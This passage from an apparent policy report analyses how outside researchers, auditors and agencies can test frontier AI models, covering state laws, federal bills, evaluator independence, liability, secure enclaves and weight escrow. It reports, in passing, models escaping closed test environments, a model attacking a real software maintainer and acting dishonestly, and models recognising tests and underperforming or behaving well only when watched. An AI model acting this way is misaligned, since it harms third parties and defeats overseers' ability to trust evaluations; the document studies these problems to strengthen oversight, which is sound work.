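On 29 September, between the reported request and its reversal, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Butcher describes it as self-regulation. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

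The companies are therefore supposed to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. This could work if the auditors spend January preparing, but it also lets companies choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what the audits will have to check. Some American bills would make outside audits compulsory.

An audit of internal controls also differs from a study of a model. An auditor could confirm that a developer tests for evaluation awareness, keeps proper records and reports the results to its board without running the university team's experiment. Such an audit would still be useful because it might reveal that the developer had ignored its own warnings, which an outside team could not discover even with perfect access to the model.

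### Who answers for harm to third parties

Most of the law in the earlier sections protects testers from developers. AISI's July test raised the problem of protecting outsiders from testers, because the maintainer of the software project had not agreed to anything. If the malicious code had reached users, they might have blamed AISI for leaving internet access on, or Anthropic for supplying a model that attacked real people with its safeguards off.

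An agreement between the tester and the developer cannot waive a third party's legal claims, and neither can a company's safe harbor.

Computer-misuse laws generally punish people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without permission. They fit poorly when a model picks its own target without the testers' knowledge or intent. A negligence claim, which depends on whether someone took reasonable care, fits better. A court would probably consider how well the tester had isolated the model and what the developer had told the tester about its behaviour.

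A liability shield for developers, modelled on the one in the CREATES Act, would place the cost on the tester, who controls the test environment. But the developer may know much more than an outside tester about how a model behaves. In September Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed. It would be fairer to protect a developer only if it had warned the tester about such behaviour.

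Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. Testers would benefit from seeing those reports before they start. A university would still be less able than a government institute to bear a large claim, so its lawyers might reasonably want insurance or an indemnity before letting the team run an unfiltered model.

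### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, notes that questions remain about the field's independence and the state of its science. The most obvious concern is money, since Apollo has tested models under contracts with developers. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits.

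The Federation of American Scientists wants the government to use federally funded research centres to assess the standards for the June order's cyber review. These centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they do not rely on developers' money. The Federation also objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It asks for published criteria for trusted partners, since the current process has none.

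Public funding can free an evaluator from commercial pressure but expose it to political pressure. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, replaced a former Anthropic employee who was reportedly pushed out after four days. In May Fall said that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential", but a month later officials stopped CAISI from publishing its reviews. These events don't show that CAISI's findings are wrong, but the public has little evidence that the agency is independent if it can't publish.

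AISI has a better record on this point. It published an unflattering account of Mythos 5 although it needed Anthropic's cooperation for future tests. Anthropic accepted the substance of the criticism and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment of the incident. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests weeks after the July incident. The request from the White House is a more plausible explanation than retaliation, but Anthropic had no duty to give AISI access and so did not have to explain its decision.

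Developers choose which private evaluators to admit, and this may matter more than the fee. An evaluator that expects to be invited back has a reason to soften its report even if it is unpaid. But an evaluator known for soft reports is of little use to a developer that wants to reassure the public, and repeated work gives testers experience that newcomers lack. Publishing the terms of each evaluation, as METR did for GPT-5, would help readers decide how much to discount the report.

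Some confidentiality is justified, because a report on how a model attacks networks can help attackers, and a developer that shares unreleased work has secrets to protect. But neither purpose requires a power to approve the text. American and British agreements could instead cap most publication delays, as the European code does, without any change in the law.

Most of these arrangements don't include the university team. Its best chance is probably to persuade AISI to run the experiment for it, using the version of the model that the developer supplies. If the developer withdrew the model halfway through, the team would have no better claim to it than AISI did in September.

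## Mandatory testing and audit in American laws and bills

Three American states have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and members of Congress have proposed federal bills that would make voluntary testing mandatory. None of the six measures below gives independent researchers access to a model. They give information or access to the public, auditors or government agencies, so the university team would learn only what those groups publish.

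| Measure | What the public sees | Who else gets information or access |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | A state agency, which receives incident reports and risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | A new state office, on similar terms |
| Illinois's law, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The same, plus a redacted audit report | An auditor hired by the developer, and state officials |
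| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026 | Similar reports, plus redacted audits and assessments | Hired auditors, licensed verifiers and federal officials |
| Secure AI Act, a federal bill of July 2026 | A register of models | The National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill of September 2025 | Little directly | The Department of Energy |

### Disclosure in California and New York

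The three state laws share most of their definitions, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and put their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They address "catastrophic risk", the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. To count, the incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control.

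Governor Gavin Newsom approved California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. Large developers must publish a framework for managing the risks of their models and a report on each new model, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They must also send risk assessments and reports of serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

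The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risk, and the report on each model must disclose whether outside evaluators took part, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. A developer that used none for a model can comply by saying so. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

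New York's law works similarly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will make the rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mentions universities only to exempt them from its duties when they do academic research on AI. This exemption helps a university that trains its own very large model, but not one that wants to study another developer's model.

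#### What developers may withhold

Under all three laws, developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. New York and Illinois also require them to describe and justify each redaction and to keep the redacted text for five years. The developer initially decides what counts as a secret. If it redacts the method behind a test result, researchers can see that the test took place but cannot judge its quality.

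Reports to the government are also mostly closed to outsiders. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and the New York and Illinois laws have similar exemptions. Researchers can therefore expect yearly summaries of incidents, with names removed, but not the reports themselves.

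#### What whistleblowers add

Whistleblower protections give outsiders an indirect check on what developers publish. An employee who knows that a published summary misrepresents a safety test can tell the authorities, who could not have discovered this from the summary. California prohibits developers from preventing or punishing certain reports and requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticised these rules but welcomed the secure channel and the duty to tell employees about their rights.

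Illinois protects employees who report a danger to state officials, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. The protection does not cover giving the same information to a university or a newspaper.

New York seems to have weakened its whistleblower protections during drafting. An earlier version of the legislation prohibited retaliation against employees, according to the National Law Review, but the final version has no whistleblower section. Employees there still have any rights they had under other laws.

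### "Trust but verify"

The reasoning behind SB 53 is often called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the problem the law tries to solve. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, while late rules may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies, which have much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and publish the evidence for it. Government bodies are supposed to check the companies' claims, and what everyone learns can inform later laws.

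The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes the same case as California's government, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

SB 53 so far relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. It does not require an audit, and most of what the state receives is the developer's own account. The Carnegie report acknowledges that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure developers tell the government enough about serious incidents. It also lists early decisions that will shape how well the law works, such as which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

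People who could do this work often move between the institutions involved. One of the Carnegie report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for California's Office of Emergency Services. Such moves spread expertise, but they also show why auditors with no ties to the industry are hard to find.

### Illinois's compulsory audit

Illinois was the first state to require an outside audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and lawmakers estimated that Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) of Capitol News Illinois. Before signing the bill, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported.

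From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts in AI model safety. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

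A university group could in principle conduct the audit, though it might not qualify if the university's endowment held shares in the developer. It would have to determine whether the developer had followed its published framework and the law's other disclosure rules. If the developer had committed in its framework to test for evaluation awareness, the auditor could check whether it had run those tests. Otherwise, the developer could pass the audit without running any.

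The auditor may see all "materials" that it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can make the auditor work on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Under these limits, an auditor could still check whether a committee met before a launch, but would find it very hard to analyse thousands of experimental runs.

Enforcement also has gaps. Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The list of violations does not expressly include refusing the auditor access, so the state would probably have to argue that an obstructed audit does not count as an audit.

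The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and the developer can still redact the report if they ask for access to it. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have required the auditor to judge whether redactions were reasonable and let the Attorney General inspect the full report. Both provisions would have made it much harder for a developer to hide a bad result by claiming secrecy.

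### Auditors and verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the federal bill closest to the Illinois law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, support it. Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its provisions come from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

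The bill's duties grow with the size of the company. A developer is "large" if, over the past three years, it has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This test would cover a well-funded laboratory with hardly any sales, which the states' revenue test misses. A large developer would need a yearly audit of compliance with its own framework, similar to the one in Illinois. The auditor would have a right of access to personnel and systems as well as documents.

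A "very large" developer, one that has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by an Under Secretary of Commerce. The IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This standard addresses the main weakness of a compliance audit, which a developer can pass by promising very little.

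IVOs would also have stronger rights than ordinary auditors:

- The developer's security rules would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information.
- The IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on its access.
- The report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first.
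- The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could see the full report and the evidence behind it.

An IVO would report at least every six months. At the pace of releases in 2026, a company could release three models between reports. The bill does not require an assessment before each release, but the Under Secretary could order an extra one at any time. If an IVO concluded that an earlier finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report this.

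#### The watch on independence

A developer would still choose its IVO, and presumably pay it. To offset this, the bill would require licence applicants to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to disclose where their money comes from. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the licensed organisations' independence and any threats to it.

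The most promising check on an IVO is the threat of losing its licence. The Under Secretary's rules would have to provide for revoking the licence if models that the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out, which gives it a strong reason to record problems. But the threat works only if someone later discovers the failure, which may go unnoticed for a long time if a model behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere.

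IVOs would also be immune from claims for losses from a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, except claims for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations could afford to do the work. But the immunity would not have blocked a claim by the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted during the British institute's July test, because no catastrophe occurred. It also would not stop a developer from suing an IVO for breach of confidentiality.

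### Testing by federal agencies

The other two federal bills would give access to the government itself. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, announced the Secure AI Act in July 2026, and King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes its terms. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on the day Newsom signed SB 53.

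| | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Secure AI Act, S.5061 | Risk Evaluation Act, S.2938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for bigger companies | High performance on tasks that pose serious risks, whatever the computing power | More than 10^26 operations |
| What the developer hands over | Whatever information the auditor or IVO reasonably needs | Weights, configuration files and the software needed to run the model | On request, code, training data, weights and details of training |
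| When | Yearly audits and IVO reports at least every six months | At least 21 days before release | Before deployment |
| Confidentiality | Redacted reports for the public, with the government's copies of IVO reports exempt from freedom-of-information requests | Some review would be classified, on terms the bill does not explain | Includes classified testing |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation per day | At least $100,000 a day, after a week's notice | At least $1 million a day |

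All three are proposals that will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes them first. In July, King & Spalding thought Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form by then, though the issues might carry over into 2027.

The Secure AI Act would replace the request in Trump's June 2026 order with a legal duty, but it would not give the NSA a veto. The agency would send the developer guidance for "voluntary vendor actions", and the developer could release the model even if the tests had found a danger or had not finished. According to King & Spalding, the bill does not explain how to settle a disagreement about results.

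Twenty-one days also leaves testers little time to go beyond the tests they already have. They may be able to find out whether a new model can break into a network, but they are unlikely to discover that it deliberately underperforms when it detects a test, because they would have to design new experiments for that model.

The minimum fine might not deter the largest companies. At $100,000 a day, refusing for a full year would cost at least $36.5 million, or about 0.7% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion. The Risk Evaluation Act would set a minimum ten times as high and would also prohibit developers that did not comply from deploying their systems.

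Both bills would let the government hold copies of the weights, which would give officials the deepest access of any American measure. It would also create a collection of several companies' most valuable models, which foreign intelligence services would try to steal. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this risk, because an IVO could work at the developer's premises.

### What is left for researchers

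In these measures, the terms that usually protect researchers protect developers instead. Davis Wright Tremaine describes a "safe harbor" in SB 53 for developers that comply with an equivalent federal standard. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would shield developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. One way to qualify would be to agree to be bound by EU safety requirements.

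The 2025 California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which first set out "trust but verify", also discussed safe harbors for outside evaluators, but the legislature left them out of SB 53. According to the legislature's analysis, the law does plan for CalCompute, a public computing platform meant to widen access to AI research. CalCompute could supply the computing power for a team's experiments on an open-weight model, but it could not give the team the weights of a closed model.

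The definition of deployment is slightly more useful. Developers have reporting duties when they deploy a model, but the Illinois General Assembly's definition excludes making a model available to others mainly for "researching, developing, or evaluating" it. A developer can therefore let a university test an unreleased model without first publishing a transparency report. The New York law and the FRONTIER Act exclude development and evaluation in similar words. These clauses remove one possible reason for refusing researchers, but they do not give researchers a right to access.

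Researchers can also report serious safety incidents to officials, since all three laws and the FRONTIER Act give members of the public some way to do so. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but not if this happened in "an evaluation designed to elicit" the behaviour. The exclusion is reasonable because otherwise every successful stress test would count as a reportable incident. But it means the university team could find strong experimental evidence of deception and still have no incident to report.

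The FRONTIER Act offers independent researchers one realistic route to access, through subcontracting. An IVO could subcontract part of an assessment to an organisation with specialised expertise, such as a university team that studies evaluation awareness. The team would have the IVO's duties of confidentiality, but the bill does not clearly extend the IVO's immunity to subcontractors. The team would also have to answer the IVO's research question, which might be close to its own if the IVO asked how far the developer's test results could be trusted.

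#### The effect on state law

The FRONTIER Act could also prevent states from giving researchers more access. Its sponsors want to avoid differing state rules, so it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including outside assessment of catastrophic risk. The ban expressly covers requirements to provide access to a model, its weights, its training data or its source code for such an assessment. It is unclear whether the ban would apply to the audit that Illinois has already enacted, since it covers only "new" obligations.

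This wording affects the two forms of legal help differently. The ban would almost certainly cover a state law that required developers to let universities study catastrophic risks. A law that only prevented developers from suing good-faith researchers for breach of contract would be more likely to survive, because it wouldn't require developers to do anything. A law against closing researchers' accounts is harder to classify, because it would require developers to keep serving them. States might also still be able to require access for research on subjects other than catastrophic risk, such as bias in hiring.

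#### A model that Congress never enacted

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, introduced in Congress in 2022 and again in 2023, would have required large social media platforms to give data to university researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved. It also contained a safe harbor for researchers and journalists who collected public information from platforms. The bill combined an access duty with a liability exemption, which is what the university team needs, but Congress did not pass it.

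Its structure would suit AI research in some ways. The National Science Foundation already judges research proposals, so developers would not choose who studied them, and researchers would not have to persuade a security agency that their question mattered. But like the EU's Digital Services Act, the bill dealt with records of what people did on a platform. An AI version would have to add rights to run experiments and specify who paid for the computing time.

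### Secret review and public scrutiny

The main argument for access through auditors and agencies is that they can compel answers and keep secrets. Some results should stay private for a time. For example, a report on how a model helped testers plan a biological attack could help a real attacker. A developer has less reason to hide such a report from an official with a duty of confidentiality. Universities can't legally compel a developer to answer, and most don't have a building secure enough for the material.

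The federal bills fit this argument better than the state laws. California and New York receive documents written by developers, and Illinois officials do not even have a clear right to an unredacted audit. Only the federal bills would let the government check for itself or send in someone it had licensed.

Critics can object that this design replaces public scrutiny with confidential review. When an agency tests a model in secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests were good, whether the agency understood the results or whether political pressure affected what it did next. Officials have already stopped CAISI from publishing its model reviews. A legal right of access would not have prevented this, because the decision concerned what the government did with its results.

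Supporters can reply that audits replace little public scrutiny. Outsiders have no access to developers' internal records today, so even a half-redacted audit report is an improvement. This is right about Illinois, where the audit does not reduce existing scrutiny. It is less convincing for the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from trying more open arrangements without creating any for researchers at the federal level.

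The FRONTIER Act handles publication better. Very large developers would have to publish each IVO report within 30 days and give reasons for any redactions, and federal or participating state officials could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seemed too broad. But the Act would also allow redactions to protect a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", a ground that is not on the New York or Illinois lists. Safety researchers most want to read about these mechanisms. A developer has a fair reason to hide details that would help attackers evade a filter, but much less reason to hide how it measured evaluation awareness.

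Confidential reviewers could also check each other's work, since the Under Secretary could order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding. Most published AI research is not checked this way. Replication by another licensed organisation would catch many ordinary mistakes, but it would be less likely to catch one that the whole group shared, such as relying on tests that models had learned to recognise. Some of the best evidence on that problem so far has come from people outside any official process, including peralice, in a forum post on Claude Fable 5.2.

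Confidential review also limits what gets studied. These laws and bills concentrate on mass deaths, enormous losses and threats to national security. An agency with 21 days and a list of weapons to consider will reasonably put off studying whether a model flatters its users or treats job applicants unfairly. Secrecy doesn't require this limit, and most such studies would reveal little that could help an attacker. Congress could let agencies handle the dangerous material and still prohibit developers from retaliating against researchers who study the rest. Signatories of the EU's code have made a similar promise not to retaliate against the evaluators they accept.

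## Research interfaces, secure facilities and escrow for model weights

A legislature could help the university team without ordering the developer to give the team its model weights. It could require the developer to open a research interface, let the team work in a supervised room, or load the model into hardware that hides each side's secrets from the other. It could also require the developer to deposit the weights with a third party that runs approved experiments.

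| Design | What the team could get | Who can see its tests | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Many queries, fine-tuning and, if the developer adds them, an unfiltered model and full reasoning traces | The developer | The developer |
| Supervised facility | All seven of its needs, for as long as the visit lasts | Usually the developer | The developer |
| Secure enclave | Any experiment that both sides approve, including one on activations | Only the team, if the enclave works as intended | Whoever hosts it |
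| Escrow | Nearly everything, though access before release only if the deposit comes early | The escrow holder | The escrow holder or a regulator |

### A research interface

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published safety research and interviewed twelve AI researchers about the access they needed. Some interviewees had dropped projects because they could not get suitable models. Seven mentioned abilities that appear only in the largest models, which outsiders can rarely examine closely.

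The paper recommends that developers build a "research API", an interface with more functions than the commercial one. It would offer:

- the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words, and control over how it picks among them,
- fine-tuning, with details of the method,
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size or the amount of fine-tuning,
- old versions that stay available after new ones come out, and
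- information about the model's size and training.

The university team needs a stable version of the model. If the developer updated the model between the runs with the extra line and the runs without it, the team could mistake the effect of the update for an effect of the line. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) notes that developers often withdraw older models, although researchers still benefit from studying them. It adds that a developer can offer its "base model", the version before fine-tuning, through an interface without releasing the weights. The team could compare the base model with the finished one to see whether later training had made the model better at recognising tests.

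Bucknall and Trager's interface leaves out one important function, the ability to inspect or change activations, because activations are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature. That was a reasonable choice in 2023, but Anthropic has since used activations to look for evaluation awareness that its models don't put in writing, so the omission would limit the team much more today. The security concern remains, because according to Bucknall and Trager, someone with comprehensive access to a model's activations can approximate its weights without much difficulty.

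A narrower function might meet the team's needs without exposing the activations. Suppose the team wants to repeat the steering experiment from open-weight models on a closed model. It could send its test-like prompts and ordinary conversations to the developer's server, which would compute the activation direction that corresponds to "this is a test" and store it under a label. The team could then choose how strongly the server applied that direction while the model answered new prompts, and would receive only the answers.

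The researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed disagreed about whether this kind of service would protect the developer. One thought outsiders could map some well-understood structures inside a model without seeing the weights. Another thought any such service would reveal a lot about the model's design, such as the number and size of its components. Both could be right, and a developer might accept some risk to its design to protect the weights.

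The forum post *Model access for third-parties* gives another reason for a better interface. It warns of a growing gap between the models available to a laboratory's employees and those available to outsiders, and argues for "model access parity", which would let outside researchers use the best models to do safety research as well as study them. A legislature could make parity fairly easy to test by requiring developers to give approved researchers the same tools that their own safety staff use.

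An interface leaves the developer in control of the experiment. The team's prompts reach the developer's servers in readable form, and the developer can close the connection. The developer can promise not to keep the prompts, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that even contracts and a ban on logging may not keep test questions from accidentally leaking into a later model's training data.

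### A supervised facility

In a supervised facility, researchers use the model on site. They might sign a confidentiality agreement, leave their phones outside, and use a workstation that connects to the model but not to the internet. Someone would check any files they wanted to take out. National statistical offices run similar facilities for economists who study confidential tax and census records.

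*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes such an arrangement for auditors, in which a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on site. It suggests that an AI system could analyse or summarise material too sensitive even for them and pass on only the results. The university team should be wary of that option because it wants to know whether a model behaves differently when examined, and a summary written by the same model, or a closely related one, would be poor evidence.

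A facility could meet all seven of the team's needs, because the developer can connect the workstation to anything its own staff use. It also suits experiments that alter the model, because the developer could give the team a temporary copy to fine-tune, then delete it after the visit.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) explains why developers would want this much control. The report, written for RUSI with support from Google, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It rates the risk of model theft as high when evaluators can read a model's internals and medium when they can only send queries. It also rates the risk of tampering and of removed safeguards as high when evaluators can change the internals. The ratings are indicative and rest partly on expert judgement, but the distinction between reading and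 changing is useful because a team that only needs to read activations should not have to meet every condition that a developer sets for people who retrain the model.

Capacity is a bigger problem. A room that hosts two teams at a time for four weeks each could receive 26 teams a year. Tlaie and Farrell's *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* describes on-site evaluation as the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". Visits are especially awkward for academics, who have to teach and often realise they need another experiment only after analysing their data.

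The developer's staff would probably also see the tests, since they would be supervising the researchers. A law could forbid the developer to record or use what its staff saw, but the researchers could not easily check whether it complied.

### A secure enclave

Secrecy matters to evaluators as well as developers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that a developer that knew what a test contained could train its model to underperform on the test or to behave safely only during it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing external evaluation methods do too little to protect evaluators' secrets.

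A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that is meant to keep both sides' secrets. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let outsiders recognise a genuine one.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. Even the cloud company that owns the machine cannot read it.
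3. The chip signs a "hash", a short fingerprint of the software that is running. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
4. The developer and the evaluator each compare the fingerprint with the one they expect. Only then does the developer send the weights and the evaluator the test.
5. The enclave runs code that both have approved, gives the result to whoever they agreed should receive it, and shuts down.

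Each side must approve the other's code but can hide any parts of its own that contain secrets. The enclave checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator therefore knows that the developer's hidden code cannot copy the questions to Google or OpenAI, even without knowing exactly what that code does.

#### The pilots

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 project by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Outside researchers studied how often the French platform Dailymotion showed its videos to users, without seeing the underlying data. In another project, OpenMined and the research group EleutherAI let third parties run their own queries on the training data of a language model that was not public.

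The British AI institute and Anthropic tried a secure enclave with OpenMined in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of its own, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. Writing and approving the evaluation, with everyone on the same call, and then running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files and running the test took only 71 seconds of that, or about 4%. The rest was time people spent on the process, even though the model and the data were both public.

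The 2026 pilot, which Google DeepMind announced on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), used real confidential data. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, which builds AI benchmarks. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

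This was a real advance, but the test was less blind than its name suggests. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, acknowledge the gaps in their technical report. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite with functions that outsiders could inspect, so AVERI had to accept it unseen. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code to confirm the fingerprint. Google's own service also verified the signed report from the chip.

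An enclave's guarantees depend on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not working together against a user. That is easier to believe when the cloud company has no stake in the test. In the pilot, Google owned the model, supplied the cloud and checked the enclave, so AVERI had to rely more on Google's good faith than it would have with an independent host.

Software mistakes can also undo the protection. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of a Meta system that uses similar hardware to process private messages. The auditors found 28 problems, eight of them severe enough that attackers might have bypassed the privacy guarantees.

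The next obstacle is scale. The Gemini pilot ran on one graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the largest models need many chips that constantly exchange data. According to the 2024 pilot's report, the timing of this traffic could leak information about the model. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

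#### What the enclave would do for the team

The team could run code in an enclave to measure the model's activations, compare them with its behaviour and return only the totals. The team could also keep its prompts secret and reuse them on the next model. The enclave itself would slow the computation by less than 5%, according to Trask and colleagues.

Keeping the tests secret from the developer prevents it from training the model on those particular questions, but does not hide them from the model. Gemini had to read AVERI's prompts to answer them, and a model that recognises an unfamiliar test from its style will recognise it inside an enclave too.

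The developer would also keep a veto, since no code runs until both sides approve it. A statute could narrow that veto by requiring the developer to approve any code that would not reveal its secrets, and by letting a regulator settle disputes. Whoever hosts the enclave pays for it and can turn it off, so the team would be safest if a third party hosted it.

### Escrow and its precedents

In an escrow arrangement, someone deposits a valuable item with a third party, which releases it or allows its use only under agreed conditions. For AI research, the developer would deposit a copy of the model, and the escrow holder would run experiments on it for approved researchers. Unlike with a research interface, the developer could not stop a study by closing an account, because it would not control the machine running the model.

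#### Software escrow

Companies have long used escrow for software. Suppose a hospital depends on a program from a small supplier. Only the supplier has the source code, the version that programmers read and edit, so if the supplier went bankrupt, nobody could repair the program. To guard against this, the supplier deposits the source code with an escrow company, and a contract lists the events that entitle the hospital to a copy, usually including bankruptcy and failure to maintain the program. A careful customer also pays the escrow company to check that the code is complete and will produce a working program.

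The escrow company stores the deposited files, updates them occasionally, and seldom has to release them. It does not normally run the program for anyone.

#### Deposits of microorganisms

Patent law provides a closer precedent. An inventor who wants a patent has to describe the invention well enough for another specialist to reproduce it. A written description may not be enough for a newly isolated bacterium, so patent offices accept a deposit of the living organism in a culture collection. Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, one deposit at a recognised collection counts in every member country.

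The collection tests whether the organism is alive and must keep it for at least 30 years, and for at least five years after the most recent request for a sample. If the culture dies, the depositor can replace it. The treaty leaves the question of who may have a sample, and when, largely to patent law.

Under European patent rules, an applicant can insist that, until the patent is granted, samples go only to an independent expert nominated by the person who requested the sample. The expert may use the sample only for experiments and may not pass it on. This is a useful compromise because a competitor can have the invention examined without getting hold of it. An escrow holder that ran the university team's experiments would play a similar role.

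The treaty also works because an inventor who refuses to deposit the organism may lose the patent. A developer that keeps its weights secret has no patent to lose, so a legislature would have to tie the deposit duty to something else the developer wants, such as permission to sell the model.

#### Why a model is harder to keep

An escrow holder can keep a bacterium in a freezer and source code on a disk, but no one can learn anything from a model without a lot of expensive hardware. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, take up 2 terabytes. Holding them would take 25 chips like the one in the Gemini pilot, and running the model would take more. If the escrow holder rented 32 such chips at an assumed price of $3 an hour each, it would pay about $2,300 a day, or $840,000 a year, before hiring any staff.

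The escrow holder would also need the developer's software for running the model, and probably some help from its engineers. Otherwise, even a complete copy of the weights might run badly, and researchers would be studying a fault in the setup. The holder could check for this by sending the same prompts to the deposited model and the public service and comparing the answers.

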